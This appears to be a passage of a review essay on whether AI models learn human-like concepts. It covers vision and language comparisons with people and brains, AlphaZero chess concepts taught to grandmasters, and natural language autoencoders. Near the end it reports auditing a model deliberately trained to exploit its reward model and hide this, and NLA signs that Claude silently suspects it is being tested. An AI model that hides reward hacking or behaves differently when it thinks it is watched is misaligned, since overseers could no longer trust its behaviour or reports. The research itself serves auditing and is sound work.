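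Finally, models could converge on concepts that no person has. The Platonic hypothesis predicts convergence on the statistics of the world, and human concepts may describe some of those statistics poorly. Training on human text and pictures probably makes models more likely to learn familiar concepts, but none of these measures tests for that. Convergence might still help researchers decide which features to study. An unfamiliar feature that recurs in many separately trained models is less likely to be a quirk of one of them, and what researchers learn about it in one model could apply to others.

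## Comparisons of models with people

Models may share features that no person would recognise, so researchers also compare them with people directly. They check whether a model makes the same mistakes as people, whether it treats the same things as similar, and whether its activations predict recordings of brain activity. In vision, training data and objectives usually affect this resemblance more than size does. In language, larger models predict brain activity better but predict reading times worse.

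### Making the same mistakes

A person and a model can each name 80 out of 100 pictures correctly and still fail on different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore introduced error consistency, which measures how far two observers succeed and fail on the same pictures:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e).

Here o is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected by chance, given their accuracies. κ is 1 if both make mistakes on exactly the same pictures, and 0 if their mistakes overlap only as much as expected by chance. In this example, e = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If ten of their mistakes are on the same pictures, o is 0.80 and κ is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38.

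*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 image models with 90 people on 17 kinds of altered picture, such as sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most kinds of picture. But most models, whatever their architecture, made the same mistakes as each other and different mistakes from people.

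More training data sometimes narrowed this gap. On five kinds of picture, including sketches and silhouettes, more accurate models made more human-like mistakes, and models trained on very large datasets did especially well. On the other twelve, where models were often more accurate than people, the more accurate models did not make more human-like mistakes. The kind of data and training seems to matter as well as the amount. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, came close to people on error consistency. Noisy Student, which learned from 300 million pictures with machine-generated labels, was very accurate but scored poorly on error consistency.

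People recognise objects mainly by shape, while many models rely on texture. Researchers test this with pictures that combine two objects, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that follow the shape, among those that follow either the shape or the texture, and people average 96 percent. Among four networks in *Beyond accuracy*, error consistency with people on such pictures rose from 0.07 to 0.20 as shape bias rose from 21 to 81 percent.

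None of the 52 models in the 2021 study matched people's shape bias, but *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports that three image generators, used as classifiers, scored between 92 and 99 percent. High scores can be misleading because, as *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out, shape bias does not measure overall accuracy. A model that classified ten pictures by shape and gave nonsensical answers for a thousand others would score 100 percent.

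### Judging what belongs together

In an odd-one-out test, people see three pictures and pick the one least like the other two. To get a model's answer, researchers measure how closely its activations for each pair of pictures point in the same direction. The picture outside the most similar pair is the odd one out.

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of choosing the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, because they give more weight to superficial features such as background colour and texture. A model would pick the cat if, say, its similarity scores were 0.6 for the fox and starfish, 0.5 for the fox and cat, and 0.3 for the starfish and cat, since the fox and starfish would be the most similar pair.

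*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared many image models with the choices of 5,301 people, using pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. People disagree so often on this test that even an ideal predictor would be right only about 67 percent of the time, while guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. How well a model matched people did not depend on its number of parameters and was barely correlated (0.1) with its accuracy at classifying photographs. Models with the same architecture but different training objectives differed substantially in how well they matched people, while architecture had no substantial effect when the objective was fixed.

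The researchers then adjusted each model's activations with a linear transformation fitted to some of the human choices. Afterwards, models trained on captioned pictures or on very large labelled sets scored 60 to 61.5 percent. Scores varied little across captioned sets ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures, so the researchers doubted that more data would close the gap.

Larger models do seem to resemble people more on some tasks. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) used the representations of 86 models to predict people's choices as they learned new tasks, and found that larger models gave better predictions. Models that predicted these choices well tended to do badly on another test of human-likeness, which checks whether a model relies on the same parts of a picture as people do. Whether models seem to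 become more or less like people as they grow can therefore depend on the test.

In 2025, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tried to close the gap through training. They first adjusted one large vision model to imitate human odd-one-out choices. They used it to produce millions of similar choices for a much larger set of pictures, and then trained other models on those. The table shows how often models agreed with people's majority choice before and after this training:

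| Kind of comparison | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At the boundary of a category | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

Models can score higher than people in this table because individuals often disagree with the majority. The largest gains came in comparisons between broad categories, where the weakest model had done little better than chance. For example, one model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures or colours before the extra training, and near other animals afterwards. Two large general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision models had done before their extra training.

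In 32 of 40 tests, the extra training also made the models better at learning a category from a single picture. The mismatch with people was therefore not necessary for ability, and researchers could reduce it without making the models larger.

### Predicting recordings from the visual cortex

A model can choose the same answers as people for different reasons. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) argues that matching behaviour is therefore not enough to show that a model represents things the way a brain does. To compare representations, researchers show the same pictures to an animal or person and to a network, then fit a weighted sum of the network's activations to each recorded brain response. They fit linear probes the same way, but to predict a property such as latitude instead of a brain response.

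The score is based on the correlation between predicted and actual responses to new pictures. Recordings are noisy, so researchers usually divide this correlation by the highest correlation that the noise allows. If a model's correlation is 0.4 and the limit is 0.8, its score is 0.5.

For years, networks that recognised objects better also tended to better predict neural activity in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing in monkeys. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) found that this trend had reversed. Across 135 networks, those that classified photographs more accurately tended to predict IT neurons less well. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) puts the turning point at about 70 percent accuracy on one standard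 benchmark.

The 2023 recordings came from only two monkeys, with 14 pictures each, although three earlier datasets showed the same reversal. The recordings also suggested a possible reason for it. Because the monkeys looked at different points in each picture, the researchers could map which parts drove each neuron. The monkeys' neurons responded strongly to faces and other objects, whereas the best-matching parts of very accurate networks responded strongly to the background. When the researchers trained six networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people consider important, the networks' predictions of activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) improved significantly.

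Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, ran a more controlled test. They trained over 600 models themselves, varying the architecture, the number of parameters and the amount of data. They scored each model on how well it predicted four areas of monkey visual cortex, and on whether it confused the same objects as primates do. They fitted these curves:

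behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16),

where C is training compute in units of 10¹³ operations. The behavioural curve keeps rising towards a perfect score, while the neural curve levels off at 0.48. But the behavioural curve rises very slowly. Halving the remaining distance to a perfect score would take 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000, times as much compute, and it is an extrapolation that the curve ever reaches 1. Additional data helped more than additional parameters did.

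Gokce and Schrimpf found that models' similarity to the visual cortex plateaued, while Linsley and colleagues found that it declined. Gokce and Schrimpf's result is better evidence about scale, because the 135 networks that Linsley and colleagues studied differed in many ways besides size and accuracy. Neither study suggests that making current vision models larger will make them more like the visual cortex.

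*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) found the same levelling off in eight datasets, including several kinds of human brain recording. The plateau can be raised, however. Scores rose most when the researchers used more brain recordings to fit the weighted sums, so some of the apparent gap between models and brains comes from having too little data to connect them. Training the models partly on brain recordings also raised most scores, with no clear sign of levelling off.

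### Language models and brain activity

Larger language models have generally predicted brain activity better. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) found that predictions of brain scans improved by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in parameters.

Other researchers have since found the same pattern in ten epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of their brains. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast, and the researchers predicted the brain's response to each word from the activations of models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters. Larger models have longer lists of activations, which could give them an advantage, but the pattern held when the researchers reduced every list to 50 numbers. It also held within a family of models, from 125 million to 20 billion parameters, that had all trained on the same text.

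The improvement stopped at about 7 billion parameters. This may be a limit of the test, because a 5,000-word podcast contains few of the rare constructions that the largest models have learned.

The best-matching layer also moved earlier as models grew. It was about three quarters of the way through the smallest model of that family, but in the largest, most electrodes matched best in the first quarter of the layers. The researchers suggested that the later layers of large models may contain representations less and less like human language processing, or that the models may make little use of those layers. If the first suggestion is right, a large model could match the brain better than a small one at its best layer while also containing much more computation with no counterpart in the brain.

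### Why larger models predict reading times worse

People read unexpected words more slowly. To test whether a model finds the same words unexpected, researchers calculate each word's surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding text).

A word with a probability of 1 in 8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Researchers measure how much adding surprisal improves predictions of reading times based on simpler factors such as word length.

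Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit…*, tested 13 models from two families. Models that were better at predicting text gave worse predictions of human reading times, based on surprisal, which is higher for words the model rates as less probable. Larger models underestimated reading times for names and overestimated them for function words such as "and" or "could".

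The proposed reason that larger models predict reading times less well is that they have memorised more text than readers have. Suppose a text gives the full name of a minor composer. After the first name, a small model might give the surname a probability of 1 in 1,024, while a large model that has memorised passages about the composer might give it 1 in 8. Most readers have never heard of him, so they slow down as the small model would predict. In 2024, Oh, Yue and Schuler argued that word frequency explains the whole trend, because larger models are especially good at predicting rare words, which people still find surprising.

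Training data seems to matter more than size here too. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times* (Oh, 2023) varied both and found that most models of ordinary size predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, then got worse. Very small models lacked the capacity to match people well, so the match improves and then worsens, as in the inverted-U curve. But this curve describes how well a model matches people's expectations, which is different from how easily people can understand its internal workings.

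The results for brains and reading times conflict less than they seem to, because extra knowledge affects the two tests differently. When researchers fit a model's activations to brain recordings, they can give little weight to features that people don't represent. Surprisal is a single number that reflects everything the model has learned, so it matches reading times less well when the model has learned things that readers don't know. A large model could therefore contain more of what people represent, along with much else.

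### Training goals and hard-to-read text

Training can also change how a model writes. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) examined text from nine recent models (including versions of Claude and GPT-5.6) and five small older or open ones. They counted features that earlier experiments had linked to reading difficulty, including long stacks of nouns, rare word combinations, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), and verbs for living things used with lifeless subjects ("this asymmetry bites").

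All nine recent models used rare word combinations and odd verb-subject pairs more often than people did in comparable text. In conversation, most of them also used more stacked nouns, placed related words further apart, and more often left out "that" in phrases such as "the house the builders finished".

The best evidence that training is responsible comes from Olmo, an open model that the researchers tested in three versions of the same size, 7 billion parameters. They translated each version's text into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces unusual wording with common wording, so a text with more unusual wording loses more rare combinations. The loss was small for the version trained only to predict text, larger for the one trained to follow instructions, and largest for the one trained to reason.

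Clark and colleagues suspect that models learn to pack information densely because developers now reward them for correct answers in mathematics and code, with limited space to work in. To test whether this could happen, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn structured data into sentences and penalised it for length. It learned to leave out optional words almost every time, whereas people include or omit them depending on context. It also left them out of similar phrases that had not appeared in training, but did so in only one of four unrelated constructions.

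This shows that a length penalty can have this effect, but not that it caused the style of the commercial models, whose training the researchers could not observe. They also counted difficult features but did not test readers. The trend is reversible, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons. The study examined models' writing, not their activations, but people often read a model's text to follow what it is doing, and a denser style makes that harder.

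### Human-like but still opaque

Even a model that matched people on all of these tests could be very hard to understand, because human brains are very hard to understand. Linsley and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that using a neural network to model the visual system replaces one black box with another. Daniel Filan based his objection to the inverted-U curve on the same comparison with brains.

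The scores do not reflect this problem. If someone rotated a network's activations and changed the weights to compensate, making its neurons unreadable, the scores would stay the same, as would nearest-neighbour agreement between models.

Comparisons with brain scans may also test very little of a network. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that reducing each image network to the fewer than ten dimensions it had most in common with other networks had little effect on its similarity to human brain scans. A large network could match the brain well on those few dimensions while most of what it represents resembles nothing in a person.

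A model doesn't have to be human-like to be understandable. People don't add numbers the way Neel Nanda's small modular-addition network does, but he found its method easy to interpret. A vision model that relies on image backgrounds is unlike a person, but anyone can understand what it is doing once researchers have found the explanation.

If a model draws the same distinctions as people, researchers should be more likely to have a word for a feature when they find one. That would make the model's parts easier to understand, but it wouldn't reduce their number or make them easier to isolate. Researchers could check whether human-likeness helps by using ratings of single neurons in image networks. More accurate networks tended to have less readable neurons, just as they tended to predict the activity of monkey neurons less well. If the same networks account for both trends, networks may become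 less brain-like and harder to read for the same reason.

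## Systems that exceed people and concepts without human words

When a system outperforms every person at a task, its differences from people may reflect knowledge that people lack. The inverted-U curve predicts that such systems will have crisp but increasingly alien concepts, and Olah guessed that AlphaGo Zero already had some. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in chess, using AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero. They found many familiar concepts in it and much that they couldn't explain. Four top grandmasters seem to have learned some of the unfamiliar concepts.

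### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games, so any human concepts in its neural network must have come from the game itself. The network takes in a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search program uses those outputs to explore possible continuations.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used linear probes to look for chess concepts in the network. They took positions from 100,000 human games and computed the values of more than 100 concepts for each position. These ranged from whether a player still has both bishops to the overall score given by Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. They fitted a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers, and repeated this at many points in a training run of a million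 steps.

Probes predicted many concepts poorly until about 32,000 training steps, when their accuracy rose quickly. From 64,000 steps on, a probe ten layers in could predict Stockfish's overall score with an R² above 0.75. Probes for random labels scored zero everywhere, so the concept probes were not simply memorising.

One concept, Stockfish's measure of threats, roughly followed the inverted U. It became easier to read from AlphaZero with linear probes as AlphaZero improved, then harder as it grew stronger still. AlphaZero may have come to weigh threats differently from Stockfish, or it may have stored the same information in a form that linear probes can't detect. The network stayed the same size throughout, so this result concerns capability, not scale.

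Some differences from Stockfish had simple explanations. The researchers examined the probe's largest errors on the overall score. In all 12 cases where the probe favoured White too much, White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through a trade of queens. Stockfish follows such trades to the end before it scores a position, so its score doesn't need to account for the coming capture, whereas the output of AlphaZero's network sometimes does.

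Accuracy in detecting the concepts on the researchers' list typically levelled off by about layer 10, so the later layers must be choosing moves or computing things that were not on the list. In the study's 2021 preprint, the researchers also split each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without using the list. They recognised some, such as a count of how many opposing pieces could move to each square, but could not make sense of most patterns in the later layers. These could be alien concepts, artefacts of choosing the wrong number of patterns, or ideas that make sense only when traced from earlier layers.

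### Finding concepts that human players lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They started with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since the differences between those versions probably arose late in training.

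In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers assumed that some concept explains the preference, and looked for a direction v that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations t moves into the preferred and rejected lines. Suppose there are only two activations, which are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) on the preferred line, and (1, 2) and then (2, 5) on the rejected one. The direction (1, 0) qualifies, because 3 > 1 and 4 > 2, but (0, 1) does not. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The method favours directions that use few activations.

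Many directions found this way apply to only one position or represent something well known, so the researchers filtered them twice. The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* describes both filters.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. If the concept was useful, this version should improve more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

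The researchers also filtered the concepts for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, then tested how well the main directions in each set could reconstruct each concept. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates passed both filters.

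A concept that strong players already knew could still pass the novelty filter if it rarely came up in their games. The concepts that passed the teachability filter are also unlike the ones it rejected, so they are weak evidence about them. Many of the rejected candidates were probably noise, but some could be real concepts that were too hard to teach even to another version of AlphaZero.

### What four grandmasters learned

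The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, four of the best players in the world. Each player solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles per round | Correct before study | Correct after study |
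|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. If the puzzles were independent and equally hard, chance would produce a gap that large about 4 percent of the time. But one player accounts for five of the 11 extra solutions. Without that player, chance would produce the remaining gap about a quarter of the time.

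The study also had no comparison group of players who studied ordinary positions between rounds. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to expect unusual moves from AlphaZero without learning any particular concept. But the scores may also understate what they learned, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. The results are encouraging, but the published version says only that they "suggest an improvement", and they can't establish how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can learn.

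The individual puzzles show more clearly what the concepts are like. One concept involves improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. One player solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward. In one of these puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn into attacking it, then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached in one move. The pawn's advance weakens the cover around Black's king, which later lets White give up the queen for a knight, a bishop and a lasting positional advantage. Provoking a pawn is an old idea, but this kind of queen sacrifice is much rarer.

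One player apparently didn't learn another concept, which involved playing for space while behind in material. The player had found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle because Black could try to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero combines familiar ideas with different priorities. They also found the concepts hard to name without oversimplifying.

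A more direct test would ask people to recognise a concept rather than find the best move. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model give a person examples and quizzes, and that the person then predict whether the concept applies to new positions.

A stronger chess network isn't necessarily harder to interpret. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a design that added over 100 rating points to Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source engine. The network learned features for well-known ideas such as forks and pins, and for less familiar patterns. But this design is easier to interpret than earlier ones, so the result doesn't show how strength alone affects interpretability.

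Not every unfamiliar concept is worth learning. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a network with 270 million parameters that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level. Its play drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Some of the network's concepts may therefore be shortcuts that work only in familiar positions.

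### Training a new word

The grandmasters learned from examples, without names for the concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need new words for machine concepts. They reject the idea that scale alone will close the gap between human and machine concepts. The gap may have seemed to narrow as models approached human ability, they say, but superhuman models will probably widen it. This prediction, like Olah's similar one, rests more on argument than on measurement.

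They think a new word would also guard against wishful labelling, because researchers who call a neuron a "sentiment" neuron may assume it represents what people mean by sentiment. A separate word would remind them to check whether it does.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long enough description in ordinary words may be able to replace a new word, but they compare this to having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". Their claim is therefore weaker than their title, since new words would make understanding easier but may not be necessary for it.

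To create a word, they add a token to a language model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. In one experiment, they had the model Gemma rate its own answers, then trained a new word to elicit answers like those it rated highly. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" this new word, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". In their example, the first request produced an effusive recipe and the second a refusal.

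Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went on to ask the model what its new words meant. They trained words for seven properties of answers, had another model combine Gemma's replies to a questionnaire into a description, and put that description in the prompt in place of the word. The table shows how much of the intended change in behaviour each version produced, with the training examples as 100 percent:

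| Property | New word | Description | First one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The descriptions mostly worked, even though the training included none. But people had chosen all seven properties in advance, so the experiment shows only that a model can describe concepts people already have. In a harder case, the word stood for answers that a stronger model would find more probable. It produced such answers 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for examples in the prompt. But a person can call up a property this way without understanding it.

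A description can also change a model's behavior in a way few people would guess from the words. When asked for synonyms of its word for single-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

### Mathematical results from AI

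Mathematics is a useful second domain because people can check a result without knowing how a system found it. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn n numbers into n others using polynomials, such as F(x, y) = (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant shows whether a map can be undone near each point. For F, it is 1 everywhere, and the map (x − y², y) undoes F completely. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map can undo the original.

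In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found with the company's model Fable 5 (Monash Lens, *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked verification dated the same day. A reader can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao noted that it was extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

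Checking the counterexample doesn't explain why it has the form it does. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen showed in *Jacobian Conjecture* that simple properties account for which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but they left explaining their coefficients as an open problem.

Experts got further with the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which an AI system produced in November 2026. The conjecture implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need. Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. His *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* describes an earlier human proof that its authors withdrew over an apparently fatal flaw.

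A result can be much harder to find than to understand, even when no machine is involved. Researchers had spent years or decades on the Sensitivity Conjecture before Hao Huang proved it. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, Aaronson estimated that the proof was hundreds of thousands or millions of times harder to find than to grasp completely. So a system can find a result that people could not, using only concepts that people can understand.

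A computer can certify a proof that nobody understands. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medalists, including Tao, accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving them is only a proxy for understanding. Harris (2026) likewise describes expanding human understanding as the primary goal of mathematics in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. By that standard, the number of problems AI has solved is a poor measure of how much people have learned.

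### Understanding the result without the network

A mathematician can understand the Jacobian counterexample completely without knowing anything about how Fable's activations led to it. Conversely, McGrath and colleagues could read many concepts from AlphaZero's network but could not explain most of its moves.

In the grandmaster study, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's activations to choose which positions to show the players, but the players learned from the moves. This partly answers Daniel Filan's point that nobody seemed to have learned anything new about Go from the internals of superhuman programs. The players still didn't learn how the network represents or computes the concepts.

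In mathematics, this often doesn't matter, because people can check a proof on its own. It matters more when a system recommends a plan that people can't check independently. They may need to know what the network based its recommendation on, and they can't learn that just by understanding the plan.

### Learnable, partly learnable or beyond people

On the most optimistic reading, people can learn superhuman concepts with enough effort. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof supports this for results, but not all results are as easy to follow as a proof, which has to spell out every step. The chess study was also a favourable case, because it selected concepts for being teachable.

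The chess evidence fits partial learning better. After studying, the grandmasters still missed more than half of the puzzles. Schut and colleagues also point out that AlphaZero can choose plans that require more calculation than people can manage. A player could therefore understand the purpose of a plan and still be unable to tell when it will work.

None of these studies found a concept that people are unable to learn, but their methods were unlikely to reveal one. McGrath and colleagues probed for human concepts, and Schut and colleagues discarded anything that a weaker network could not learn. A concept beyond people could be among the unexplained patterns in AlphaZero's later layers, where nobody could yet tell it apart from noise.

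Researchers could run a better test by teaching the same concepts to people and to a weaker network, with far more than four examples each and no fixed time limit. If the network kept improving on new positions while people did not, that would be evidence of a concept people can't learn. Researchers would have to repeat the test on networks of several sizes to find out whether such concepts become more common with scale.

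## AI systems as interpreters of other AI systems

If a model's concepts take people too long to learn, other AI systems might explain them. Evan Hubinger thought such help might prevent the final decline in the inverted-U curve. AI systems can now describe activations in English, answer questions about them and run their own experiments. Some of their explanations have helped researchers find real problems, but many contain false claims.

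### The bootstrapping argument

The hope is that each generation of AI systems can help people understand the next. The argument has three premises:

1. Capable models can do useful interpretability work.
2. They do it better as they become more capable.
3. A model that people already trust can interpret a slightly stronger one.

If all three are true, people could verify one model themselves and have it check a slightly stronger one, which could then check the next. Researchers could use this chain to understand larger networks even if those networks were harder for people to understand unaided.

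Interpreters would have to improve at least as fast as their subjects become harder to explain. In OpenAI's 2023 study, explanations scored higher when the explainer was larger and lower when the subject was larger. Mistakes could also accumulate. If each check has a 95 percent chance of being right, and mistakes are independent, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰). *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects to the whole strategy because companies would be relying on an untried technique for a problem they don't expect to solve themselves.

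### How a natural language autoencoder works

An SAE describes activations with a dictionary of features, which someone then has to label. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with English text. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the subject model:

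1. The verbaliser receives the residual stream at one token, inserted into its prompt in place of a word, and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the original activations.

Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original list of activations and ĥ is its reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. It writes explanations, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that leads to good reconstructions.

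A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives activations in place of a word, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They then trained both parts of the NLA on those guesses. After this warm start, the NLAs explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in activations. Further training raised this to between 60 and 80 percent in three Claude models.

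This objective doesn't require explanations to be true, or even readable, so the two parts could have developed a private code. There is little sign that they did, since paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 produced worse reconstructions than the NLAs for two smaller Haiku models, but its explanations did best on four of five tests of whether they contained known information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the NLAs had different training budgets, so this isn't a controlled comparison of model sizes.

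### Using NLAs to audit Claude

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. Its NLA explanations referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. The researchers therefore suspected, and then found, training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

NLAs also suggested that Claude often suspected it was being tested without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this on 26 percent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to reduce these signs. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the activations might represent artificial wording or benchmark formatting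 rather than a belief about being tested.

A separate experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. This training gave the model odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent then tried to find the motive behind these habits without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one.

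The NLA clearly helped, but the agent still failed in at least 85 percent of attempts. The researchers also placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a relevant feature. NLAs at a later layer often produced text about the habits but not the motive. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

NLAs also make things up. About 64 percent of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the theme of a text were accurate, but only 28 percent of its claims about particular people or things were, and 24 percent of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more reliable when they recurred over several tokens. They could check claims about a text by reading it, but there is no similar record for checking claims about the model's reasoning.

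### Good reconstructions from false explanations

Other researchers have tested how much an NLA depends on its warm start. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the guesses that Claude supplied. In one version, they told Claude to make every statement false.

| Claude's guesses | Variance explained after training | Accurate claims after warm start | Accurate claims after training |
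|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although more than 99 percent of its claims were false. Training also made the normal NLA's explanations less accurate. One reason may be that both NLAs usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which seems to be enough for a decent reconstruction. An NLA whose warm start described only the end of each text explained 67 percent of the variance.

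Training did remove useless material. When the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess, the NLA stopped repeating it within 100 training steps. The experiments used one small, fairly old model, and its NLA was much less accurate than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6. The problem may therefore be less severe in stronger models, but the experiments still show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true explanations.

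Šekrst and Geld also make the general point that an explanation can identify an activation without describing what it does, just as a catalogue number can identify a book without describing its contents. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore evaluates each claim in an explanation separately.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can become less useful during training even as their reconstruction improves. Their NLAs for Qwen3-8B improved on every test in the first 100 steps, then got worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model solved mathematics problems.

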